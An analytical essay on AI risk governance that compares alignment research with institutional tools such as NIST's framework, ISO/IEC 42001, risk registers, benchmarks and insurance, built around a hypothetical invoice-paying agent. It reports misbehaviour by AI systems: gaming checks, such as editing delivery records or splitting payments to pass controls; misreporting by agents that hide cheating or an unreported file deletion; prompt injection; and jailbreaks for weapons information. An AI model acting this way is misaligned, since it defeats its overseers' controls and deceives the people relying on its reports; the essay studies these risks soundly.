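# The shift in AI risk governance from alignment research to institutional oversight, and what it leaves out

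## Alignment research, risk management and the argument for moving from one to the other

AI risk governance is how companies, governments and outside bodies try to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Many of the people most worried about very capable AI have focused on alignment research, the technical work of making a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend, and checking that they do. As companies put frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to work, other tools have come into use, most of them from ordinary corporate practice. They include risk registers, certified management systems, audits, insurance, board committees and disclosure rules, and on the political side the White House accord of September 2026. Institutional oversight is the general term for governing AI in this way, through organisations that are responsible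 and accountable for it.

Responsibility usually falls on the developer, which trains the model, and the deployer, the organisation that puts it to use. The deployer has often bought the model without seeing how the developer made it.

### An agent that pays invoices

In a hypothetical case, a mid-sized manufacturer buys access to a frontier model and sets it up as an agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions in software as well as answering questions. The agent reads incoming invoices, matches each one against a purchase order and a delivery note, and schedules the payment. One month it pays $80,000 for parts that never arrived.

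Alignment researchers want to know why the agent acted as it did. It may have misread a scanned page, which is a plain error. A fraudster may have hidden an instruction in the invoice, which is a security failure. Or training may have rewarded the model for finishing tasks, so that it learned to edit the delivery record until the match succeeded. That would be misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims or uses means its developers did not intend. Most of the remedies have to come from the developer. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) follows an earlier classification that groups these remedies into three categories: learning from feedback, where people or other models compare answers and training favours the preferred ones; assurance, which covers written principles and safety evaluations; and governance, which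 covers risk assessment before release and monitoring after it.

The manufacturer's risk manager instead starts by asking who approved the agent, which accounts it can touch and up to what sum, who checks a sample of its payments, and who bears the loss when one goes wrong. None of this requires a theory of the model's motives. A rule requiring a human signature for any payment above $10,000 would probably have caught the $80,000 whatever the cause, which is a large part of the appeal. But an agent that splits the bill into nine payments of under $9,000 gets past the rule, unless someone anticipated that.

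Rules like the payment cap belong to enterprise risk management, a company's process for listing, ranking, addressing and reporting risks to its objectives. Many companies organize this work using the three lines model. In the invoice case, the accounts team is the first line. It runs the agent, so it is responsible for the risk, sets the limits and corrects the errors. The risk function, the second line, writes the policy and challenges the accounts team's decisions, such as why the cap is $10,000 and not $2,000. Internal audit, the third line, checks the work of both and reports to the board.

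Internal audit produces assurance, an evidence-backed statement by someone other than the responsible team that a control or claim holds. In an external audit, an outside body makes that statement against stated criteria. An auditor of the invoice agent might confirm that the cap was in force on sixty sampled days and that a named manager signed every larger payment. These findings are useful, but they give the board almost no evidence about whether the model edits records when a match fails.

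Risks are usually ranked by multiplying likelihood by loss. Duplicate payments that cost $2,000 each and happen fifty times a year rank equally with a $1 million fraud that happens once a decade, because both average $100,000 a year. A tail risk is the risk of an outcome that is very unlikely in any year but far worse than ordinary losses. A catastrophic risk is a tail risk of mass death or very large damage. The same calculation applies to both in principle, but nobody has a record of past events from which to estimate the likelihood.

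The two approaches overlap more than the invoice case suggests. As Sarkar and Faik point out, somebody in an organisation chooses the people who rate a model's answers, writes their guidelines, settles their disagreements and decides which harms to put first. Those decisions shape the values the model reproduces, so anyone who examines only the model misses where its values came from. Sarkar and Faik propose a procedure for identifying whether market, professional, state or other reasoning drove each decision, and illustrate it with a tutoring system. Their argument is a good reason to examine the companies that make models as well as the models themselves, but it is not evidence that examining companies can replace testing models.

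### The argument in four steps

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the strongest general case for institutional oversight. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. The argument below for moving from alignment research toward oversight draws heavily on the paper, though not every step is theirs.

1. Models now sit inside ordinary work. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a World Internet Conference report, describe applications moving from producing information to supporting decisions and carrying out tasks, and they find that deeper adoption lets risks into business processes more readily. Use was already wide a year earlier. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply by critics of Narayanan and Kapoor, cites surveys in which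 62% of programmers used AI to help write code and 51% of government employees used it daily or several times a week. Breadth is not depth, however. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found 40% of US adults using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. That figure is more than two years old.

2. Much of the harm depends on the setting. A model that receives a request for a persuasive email cannot tell whether the sender is a marketer or a thief after passwords, because the rest of the plan sits in the thief's own code. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse have to sit downstream of the model, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training. The invoice agent fits the pattern. The same model with permission to read invoices and no permission to pay them could not have lost the $80,000 by itself.

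3. Neither a buyer nor a court can verify alignment. Tests sample a model's behaviour, and good behaviour in the sample may not carry over to a situation that nobody tried. The buyer sees even less than the developer, usually an interface and some documents. Specialists struggle as well, as METR's outside review of Anthropic's misalignment claim showed in October 2026. A court can, on the other hand, establish from contracts, permissions and logs whether the manufacturer capped the agent's payments and whether anyone read the alerts.

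4. Societies already have machinery for assigning responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor list American steamboats, garment factories, meatpacking, mines and early aviation, industries in which firms raced to cut corners on safety because other people bore the cost. Once regulation made the firms bear it, the races stopped. The instruments were standards and inspection, liability, and labels that told buyers what they could not see for themselves. Self-driving cars are the modern example: Cruise deployed aggressively and lost its licence, while the more cautious Waymo pulled ahead.

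The fourth step is less secure than the list of industries suggests, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as a counterexample. Social media companies arguably neglected safety for years, and neither markets nor regulators corrected them quickly. It is easy to trace a crash to a car, whereas researchers still dispute which harms to attribute to a recommendation feed. AI will have applications of both kinds. The four steps, if granted, give good reason to want strong institutions whatever happens in alignment research, but they don't show that institutions would be enough on their own.

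### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they compare its importance to that of electricity and the internet. In a later clarification, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the better title. Their case for institutions starts from how slowly technologies spread. A new method has to become a product, people have to adopt the product, and organisations have to restructure around it. Each stage can only go so fast. Factory owners needed nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station to get productivity gains from electricity, because they first had to redesign their factories. If AI spreads at anything like that pace, regulators and companies can learn from small failures before they face large ones.

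The two approaches also intervene at different points in the feared sequence, in which AI becomes more capable, then more powerful, and people lose control of it. Many alignment researchers expect capable systems to gain power and try to ensure that these systems do not use it against people. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capability from turning into power. They draw on engineering practices that predate AI: giving a system the least access it needs, making its actions reversible, installing circuit breakers that halt it at set limits, and monitoring and auditing it. The invoice agent's payment cap is a small example of this approach.

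"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that leading models have shown some deception, and treats it as an engineering problem. It calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, but research could settle the question. It compares this to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the doubt. It also expects organisations to filter out misaligned systems before giving them much responsibility. For example, a company would stop using a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly, long before it put the robot in charge of a factory.

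They conclude that policy should aim for resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning. This includes early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, transparency rules for developers and more technical expertise in government. The programme is meant for public institutions as much as for companies, and it goes well beyond a corporate risk register. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few actors, because it concentrates the market and leaves everyone exposed when the restrictions fail. Their analysis does not cover military AI.

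The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, disputes the premise about time. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, not cautious institutions such as hospitals and courts. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, in most cases without a hospital having decided that they should. This example weakens the case for institutional oversight more than the essay suggests, because an approval process cannot govern a use that nobody submits for approval.

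The AI Futures Project grants that limits and monitoring work as controls on systems near human ability and gain valuable time, but it doubts that they hold against something much more capable than the people running them. It compares the problem to that of an intelligence agency, which has excellent computer security and still worries that its own staff may be spies. On speculative risk, it replies that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor class as non-speculative. The middle half of estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. The project also recalls early March 2020, when cautious people thought that predicting a global pandemic required too many unproven assumptions.

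The point about speculative risk seems right, since not knowing whether a risk is zero is a poor reason to budget as if it were. But it applies only partly to Narayanan and Kapoor, who do ask for research and for precautions that would help under either view. The dispute about control is harder to settle because it depends on how capable the systems become and how fast.

By November 2025 the two camps had set out their shared views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that alignment is unsolved and that models will go on being misaligned, often in ways that evaluations do not catch. Both therefore say that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it the power to cause a catastrophe. They also want independent auditors to evaluate frontier systems during training as well as at the end. They still disagree about whether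 anything short of alignment could control "strong AGI", which they define roughly as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and cheaper. The AI 2027 camp expects other controls to fail at that point. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if such a system arrived within a decade, their framework would have failed or stopped being useful.

In 2026 the debate moved to the economy and misuse. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, found average growth and unemployment under 5% and thought the normal view fitted much of the evidence. He then asked what happens if AI starts to build better AI, which Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance of happening by 2028. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their argument about slow adoption had only ever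 applied to jobs. Attackers do not have to wait for organisations to change. Kapoor and Narayanan would counter them with resilience measures, such as AI-assisted security testing for schools and hospitals and better screening of synthetic DNA orders, because restrictions on frontier models delay attackers by a few months at most.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and they describe the US government's record on it as underwhelming. When they wrote, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing rules, which both camps support. The best general case for institutions therefore depends partly on institutions that do not exist yet.

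Other critics dispute the reasoning but not the policy. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual early effects do not imply that AI is continuous with past technologies, but allows that the policy conclusions may be correct. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that dismissing the superintelligence view would be wrong, given how many well-informed people hold it. Narayanan (2026) has also qualified his own framework. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, he defended it as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as AI that improves itself.

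Concern about loss of control extends beyond bloggers and forecasters. The 2026 International AI Safety Report divides the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (August 2026), the malfunctions include loss of control and the misalignment of advanced AI. This list doesn't show how likely each risk is, but it groups an agent that escapes its operators' control with one that merely breaks, and the payment cap was designed with breakage in mind. The same article refers to "numerous recently disclosed rogue model hacking incidents". Such incidents are far from catastrophes, but models acting outside their bounds are no longer only hypothetical.

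Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh take a middle position. They think the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still poorly understood. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, they want developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds fixed in advance and the means to take over a system, roll it back or shut it down. This requires both technical tests and institutional authority, because a threshold is of little use if nobody can measure whether a model has crossed it.

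### Four claims against relying on institutions

The objection to the shift comes down to four claims, and evidence can count for or against each of them.

Firms count only their own losses. Suppose the manufacturer is worth $200 million and its use of AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of doing $50 billion of damage to other people. The expected cost to society is $5 million a year. The manufacturer cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $20,000 a year, and a sensible manager will spend accordingly. A firm worth W that might cause a loss L with probability p faces an expected loss of p × min(L, W), while the expected loss to everyone together is p × L. The two are equal for small losses such as duplicate payments, but in a catastrophe the firm's share is smaller, and the gap grows with the size of the disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that regulation can push the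 outside cost back onto the firm, as it did in mining and meatpacking. They concede that a careless company's bankruptcy is little comfort if the company takes civilisation down with it. The argument would be much weaker if liability law or insurance made firms pay in advance for damage larger than their own worth.

Risk managers cannot rank disasters that have no precedent. The premise comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, who write that AI risk has neither a useful reference class (a set of similar past events from which to take a frequency) nor a precise model, and that estimates vary by orders of magnitude. In the manufacturer's register, if the chance of the $50 billion disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected annual damage is $50 million and the item goes to the top of the list. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected damage is $50,000 and the item ranks below duplicate payments.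 Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policy should not rest on such numbers. A risk manager who agrees still has to decide where the item goes, and the easy choice is to leave it off. A register or an insurer's price list that ranked such an event by a method other people could check would be evidence against the claim that these disasters cannot be ranked. A company might also stop ranking these cases and set a fixed rule instead, such as halting work if a model shows a specified ability.

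Audits check procedure more easily than model behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor recount how a sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic looked accurate in internal validation, then missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly flagging cases that doctors already suspected. An auditor who asked only whether validation had taken place would have passed it. Outside researchers could count the missed cases because sepsis becomes apparent within days. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test would be much harder to catch. A record of outside auditors finding dangerous behaviour that the developer had missed, and of the developer changing course as a result, would be evidence against the claim that audits check procedure more easily than behaviour.

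Much of the danger arises inside the developer, before any customer is involved. The two camps differ most directly on this point. Narayanan and Kapoor see both benefits and risks as coming mainly from deployment. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive adopters to be the AI companies themselves, which face little regulation and can use a new model for AI research immediately. The manufacturer's three lines begin at the purchase, so they cover none of this. In Asterisk, both camps agree that rapid capability gains in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, so anyone who thinks such gains are possible has reason to accept much of the claim that danger arises inside the developer. One could test that claim by counting the serious incidents that began with a model no customer was yet using, and by checking who outside the company found out.

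### Is alignment research shrinking?

The available headcounts suggest that oversight work is growing alongside alignment research rather than replacing it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 300 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 100 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. By 2025, the estimates were 600 and 500. Technical work had doubled, but its share of the field had fallen from three quarters to a little over half.

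The change in share is probably smaller than that. The same analysis fits growth rates of 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. Projecting those rates back from 2025 gives roughly 340 technical and 230 non-technical workers in 2022, so the earlier count seems to have missed many of the policy people. By that estimate, the technical share fell only from about 60% to 55%. The analysis relies on team pages, LinkedIn profiles, published output and some guessing, so these figures are all uncertain.

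The categories also don't match the question. "Technical safety" includes security, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and evaluations as well as alignment. The non-technical count covers only organisations devoted to AI safety, so it omits the auditors, insurers and corporate risk staff who do most of the institutional work this argument is about. Their numbers could have grown a great deal without changing the estimate. The count does support the modest conclusion that, up to 2025, technical safety research was growing in absolute terms and oversight work was growing faster alongside it.

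The leading advocates of institutions do not ask for less alignment research either. In Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor join their critics in calling for investment in it, including work on reading models' written reasoning and on supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. Many governments have set up offices before they have the tests and incident reports that those offices would need. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed the readiness of 24 countries from public information up to the end of August 2026. They found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical safety and evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

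## How a company governs a model it has bought: the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

The manufacturer in the invoice case can base its controls on two published documents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a general method for managing AI risk in January 2023, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 followed that December. The two overlap a good deal. The practical difference is that a company can pay an outside body to certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, while NIST does not certify companies.

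### The invoice agent under the NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and applies to organisations of any size in any sector, whether they build AI or buy it. More than 240 organisations contributed to it, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, and a revised version is in progress. The framework divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" applies to everything an organisation does with AI, while "map", "measure" and "manage" apply to particular systems and stages.

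The Govern function comes first because somebody has to be responsible for the agent. The manufacturer's finance director might take that role, and the board might approve a policy that no AI system releases more than $10,000 without a human signature. NIST stresses the role of senior leadership because it believes executives influence how everyone else treats risk. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, within any limits set by law or its industry.

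Mapping means writing down what the agent is for, what it can access and who could be harmed if it fails, including outsiders such as suppliers whose bank details appear on the invoices. A careful map would record that the agent can edit the delivery log as well as read it, and somebody might then ask why it needs to. Removing that permission would stop a misaligned agent from causing the $80,000 loss by editing the log, even if nobody had yet tested for that behavior.

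To measure the risk, the company could run the agent on last year's invoices with forty forgeries mixed in and count how many it tries to pay. NIST cautions that results from a controlled test may not match live use, and that people can game or oversimplify a metric. To manage the risk, the company might respond to the result by lowering the cap, having a clerk check a weekly sample, and writing down the risk that remains and the steps for switching the agent off.

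Much of the published guidance gives little help with measuring risks. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) cite a count of at least 74 classifications of AI risk and complain that almost all of them only list risks. They work for Eticas, an auditing firm, so they have an interest in making this complaint, but they support it by taking one risk from a name to a grade.

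One example is the leakage of personal data, which is a risk for an agent that reads suppliers' details. Testers put an email address into the model's working context and count how often the model later reveals it. GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, never revealed the address without an example of disclosure, but it did so 51% of the time after one example and 84% after three. Eticas converts each rate into a severity from 0 to 5 and grades on the worst, which here gave an E, the lowest grade. Averaging the three rates to 45% would have hidden the fact that the model protected the address when it had seen no examples and often revealed it once it had. The figures come from a public benchmark on an old model, and Eticas calls its severity thresholds a first pass.

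The same entry also lists data leaks between customers of a shared system. Galdon Clavell and colleagues had not yet built a test for these leaks, and they show this gap more openly than most catalogues do. A buyer of a shared model would very much want such a test.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard with the same structure as the older ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. It sets requirements for how a company runs its AI work, but no pass mark for any particular model.

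The manufacturer first chooses a scope, such as "the use of AI in accounts payable at head office". A chatbot in the sales department then falls outside both the management system and the certificate, so anyone relying on a certificate should read the scope statement first.

Within the scope, the company assesses the risks to its own objectives and, separately, the impact of its AI systems on individuals, groups and society. The impact assessment partly answers the objection that firms count only their own losses. The company has to consider other people's losses and document that it did, but it does not have to spend as if those losses were its own.

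The company then goes through the 38 controls listed in an annex, which cover matters such as roles, data quality, event logs and suppliers, and writes a statement explaining which ones it applies and why it leaves out the rest. The $10,000 cap is the manufacturer's own way of putting a general control into effect and does not appear in the standard.

Internal auditors then check whether staff follow the system, and senior managers review the findings. Next, the certification body audits the company, usually in two stages. Its auditors first read the documents to see whether the company is ready, and later interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe. If three of the sixty sampled days lack a manager's signature on a large payment, the auditors record a nonconformity, which the company has to correct. A certificate normally lasts three years, with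 a surveillance visit at least once a year and another full audit at the end. ISO doesn't issue certificates, but a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what certification bodies need to know and do when they audit AI management.

The certificate shows only that, on the evidence the auditors sampled, the company was running a management system of the required kind within the stated scope, not that the agent pays the right invoices or that the developer trained the model well. An agent that edits delivery records could operate for months under a fully conforming system if the company had considered the risk, judged it small and written down why. The developer might also replace the model behind the same interface a week after the surveillance visit. A good management system would require a new test, but the auditors would not review it until the following year.

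Following the standard is still worthwhile for ordinary failures. After the $80,000 payment, a company that had really followed it would know who approved the agent, have logs of what the agent did, and have to look for the cause and fix it. Particular people would be answerable inside the company, and a court would have records to examine.

Reliable figures on how many companies follow either document are hard to find. NIST keeps no register of who uses its framework. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates can be counted, but a count would treat a certificate for one back office the same as one for a whole bank. Many of the available adoption figures come from firms that sell compliance software or advice, and are based on managers' reports about their own companies. A law firm summarising NIST's draft guidance on AI and cybersecurity in the National Law Review says that many organisations lack the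 dedicated resources to manage these risks, which is plausible, but it gives no number. The case for either document therefore rests more on its design than on evidence of results.

### A risk register with a disaster in it

Many companies rank risks on a five-by-five matrix, scoring likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. Neither NIST nor ISO prescribes this method. The register below and all its numbers are illustrative. A likelihood of 1 means less than once a century, 4 means once every one to three years, and 5 means more than once a year. An impact of 1 means a loss under $10,000, 5 means a loss over $10 million, and each band in between covers a tenfold range.

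| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Average damage a year, to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of suppliers' data ($400,000 every two years) | 4 | 3 | 12 | $200,000 |
| Payment for goods that never arrived ($80,000 every five years) | 3 | 2 | 6 | $16,000 |
| Duplicate payments ($2,000 each, fifty times a year) | 5 | 1 | 5 | $100,000 |
| Disaster ($50 billion, a 1 in 10,000 chance each year) | 1 | 5 | 5 | $5 million |

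The leak scores 12 and the disaster scores 5, the same as duplicate payments and less than a single bogus invoice, although the disaster's average annual damage is 25 times the leak's.

One problem is that the top band has no upper limit. A loss of just over $10 million and a loss of $1 trillion both score 5, though the second is about 100,000 times as large. The lowest likelihood band also has no lower limit, so an event expected once in 200 years scores the same as one expected once in a million years.

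Adding more impact bands would not fix the ranking. If the scale continued in tenfold steps, $50 billion would fall in band 8, and 1 × 8 is still less than 12. Each band represents ten times the loss of the one below it, but adds only one point to the score of a very unlikely event. A company could avoid this by multiplying the estimated probability by the estimated loss, as in the last column, but nobody has a good estimate of the disaster's probability.

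The missing upper limit makes no difference to the manufacturer, which can lose no more than the $200 million it is worth. Finer distinctions among losses above $200 million matter to the people who would bear the rest of the damage.

This register falls short of the NIST framework, which defines harm to include harm to communities, society and the planet as well as to the organisation. The framework also states that being unable to measure a risk does not make it low, which is a reason not to leave the disaster off the list just because no one can estimate its probability. Some researchers wanted the framework to go further while NIST was still writing it. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) offered guidance on events with catastrophic consequences for whole societies.

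A simple fix would be to send any risk in the top impact band to the board, whatever its score. Eticas grades on the worst result for similar reasons. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not be readily applicable where people cannot yet agree how much risk is tolerable. A board that received the disaster as a separate item would at least have to discuss it. But it would want to know how likely the disaster was, and the manufacturer could tell it very little.

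### What the buyer cannot see

The manufacturer can watch what the agent does with its own invoices, but it cannot inspect the training data or the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. It also cannot see most of the developer's internal tests, including any bad results that stayed private. In its discussion of third-party systems, NIST notes that a developer may not be open about how it measured risk, and may have measured it in a way that doesn't fit the buyer's use. The developer, in turn, often does not know what its customers will do with the model, so neither side has all the information a proper assessment would need.

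Asking the agent does not help much. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, meaning that models reached the goal by means the task did not allow (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). A Chinese news report on those results, 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, adds that the models did not always admit to cheating when researchers asked, and that reading their written reasoning did not catch every case. If specialists with full transcripts miss some of the cheating, an accounts team reading summaries will probably miss more.

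A further danger is that many companies will suffer the same loss at once, which no single company's register shows, however carefully its staff fill it in. Suppose 2,000 manufacturers use the same model to pay invoices, and each expects to lose $80,000 to a forged invoice about once in five years. If the losses are independent, about 400 companies are hit each year, and that number varies little. If the losses instead come from a shared weakness, such as a form of hidden instruction that works on every copy of the model, no company loses anything in four years out of five, and in the fifth all 2,000 lose $80,000 each, a total of $160 million.

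Each company's register is the same in both cases, with a likelihood of once in five years, a loss of $80,000 and a score of 6. The average number of victims is also the same, at 400 a year, but the spread around that average differs. With N companies and a yearly probability p, the standard deviation is √(Np(1−p)) when failures are independent, or about 18 companies here. When they all fail together, it is N√(p(1−p)), or 800 companies. A bank that lends to many of these manufacturers would care a great deal about the difference, but it may not know which model any of them uses.

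NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI, a companion to the main framework, recognises the correlated failures that can follow when many organisations rely on the same model, and calls this "algorithmic monoculture". The framework also tells organisations to prepare for failures in important third-party systems. A manufacturer, for example, could keep a second model ready or have clerks who still know how to pay an invoice. Those measures protect the company that takes them, but finding out how many companies depend on one model takes someone who can see which models they all use, such as a regulator or an insurer with many similar customers.

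### What buyers can now compare

In December 2026 buyers got better information about the models on sale. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record from the AI security startup Gray Swan, covers 78 model releases. Gray Swan writes the tests and keeps them private so that the questions stay out of training data. Its test of reward hacking, which means cheating to satisfy a check without doing the job properly, covers 20 models across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, cheating in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst, cheating in 62.8%.

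In one scenario that resembles the invoice case, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A payment agent that alters a delivery record to close its task would be behaving in much the same way.

The confidence intervals are wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the table may be noise. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be noise, and it would give a buyer considering both models a strong reason to drop one of them.

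The best model's cheating rate of eight in a thousand can't be applied to all the manufacturer's invoices, because Gray Swan chose its scenarios to measure cheating and did not draw them at random from a company's work. Gray Swan calls the tasks ordinary, and many of them may be, but most invoices match their paperwork and give an agent no reason to cheat. Nobody knows how many of the manufacturer's 10,000 monthly invoices would give it one; the number could be 5 or 500. If it were 50, and the agent cheated on those as often as in the tracker, the best model would cheat about once in two and a half months and the worst about 31 times a month.

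The cheating rate also depends on the instructions and surroundings. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and found that stricter instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. For four of the models, however, the stricter wording made cheating more common in some cases. AISI's cybersecurity tests, which ran each of five models 475 times, found rates between 7.8% and 14.1%.

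The behaviour of an agent's teammates seems to matter even more. In experiments with more than 20,000 agents, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 33% cheated when they had no earlier work to copy, and 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A manufacturer that tests one agent alone and then runs thirty with a shared log has not tested how the agents affect one another.

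Reports from actual use can't supply the missing rate either. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents that users posted in public, 121 of which its automatic classifier rated as severe. The reports are unverified, and there is no count of the tasks that went well. Still, the reports do show that agents misbehave outside laboratories, sometimes with serious consequences.

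For the invoice agent, the tracker's results on hidden instructions may matter more than its results on cheating. Anyone can send the manufacturer an invoice, so an agent that obeys instructions hidden in documents exposes the company to fraud. The models rank differently on this test. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest, while attackers had a 94.3% probability of getting through to Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL over 15 attempts. A sensible buyer would look at both sets of results and then run its own test with forged invoices.

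Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers, so buyers have some reason to want a second tracker from another organization. The tracker still weakens the claim that buyers must rely on the developer's word alone, because it gives them an outsider's view of a limited sample of the model's behavior.

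### Who could act on the instruction to stop

The most demanding sentence in the NIST framework covers unacceptable risks, such as when significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already happening, or catastrophic risks are present. In such cases, NIST writes, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage the risk sufficiently. A fixed rule like this could bypass the matrix, because a catastrophic risk triggers it even when a data leak scores higher.

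The complaint that the standard texts ignore catastrophe is wrong, at least for NIST's. One of the twelve risks in NIST's generative AI profile, which might count as catastrophic, is that a model could make it easier to obtain the knowledge or designs needed to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The profile also suggests that organisations plan how they would halt a system whose risk is unacceptable.

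Those passages are harder to act on, because the framework gives no threshold for when a catastrophic risk is "present". It is also voluntary and leaves risk tolerance to each organisation, so the company that would lose money by stopping decides whether the condition applies. NIST acknowledges that using the framework will not by itself create the right incentives.

In the manufacturer's case, the head of accounts can switch off the agent in an afternoon, the risk function can recommend doing so, and the board can cancel the contract. None of them can halt the model's development or stop another customer from using it. They would also have no reason to test whether a system bought to read invoices can help design a pathogen. If they found that it could and cancelled, the developer would lose one customer, and a person looking for that help would still have access to the model.

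The tracker gives them a little more information. Gray Swan's single attempts to get past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A procurement team could prefer the safer model, and if enough large customers did the same, developers would have a commercial reason to improve their safeguards. But an attacker can try more than once, and can choose the model with the weakest safeguards whatever the manufacturer buys.

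Some deployers can prevent a disaster by refusing to deploy an agent, because the disaster could happen in their own operations. This is true of a water utility considering an agent for its control room, or a laboratory whose agent would order synthetic DNA. Large buyers could also require in their contracts that the developer tell them when an internal test crosses a stated danger threshold, which would at least give their boards something to act on. For everyone else, NIST's instruction to stop development effectively applies to the developer, which has the test results and is the only party to the contract that can stop training the model.

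## Insurance and certification for AI agents

Some people see insurance as a way to govern AI agents as well as to share the cost of their mistakes. A manufacturer that cannot see inside its model can still pay an insurer to bear part of the loss when the model fails. The insurer then has its own money at stake. It may also cover hundreds of companies that use the same model, which would let it notice patterns that none of them could find alone.

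### How an insurer makes its customers careful

Steam boiler insurance is the standard example of oversight by insurers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in Connecticut in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. Owners who ignored the engineers' advice risked losing their coverage.

An insurer of invoice agents could do something similar. In an illustrative case, the manufacturer loses $80,000 to a bogus invoice once every five years, an average of $16,000 a year, and the insurer charges $20,000 a year to cover it. The insurer finds that customers who require a human signature on large payments lose money half as often, so it offers them the same cover for $10,000. If the signatures take up $4,000 of a clerk's time each year, requiring them saves the manufacturer $6,000 a year. When a claim arrives, the insurer pays it and checks the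 logs to find out how the money was lost. If the cause was an instruction hidden in a scanned page, the insurer can require every customer to test for hidden instructions before renewal.

To make AI agents safer, an insurer has to know which precautions work and check that customers take them. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can do this. They point to cyber insurance, which they say has done little to make policyholders more secure.

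### The AIUC-1 standard

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, wants to supply the missing knowledge about precautions. Its *The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15M* (2025) argues that companies hesitate to use agents because they do not know which tools to trust or who will be accountable if one fails. AIUC aims to address this by certifying agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and selling insurance for them.

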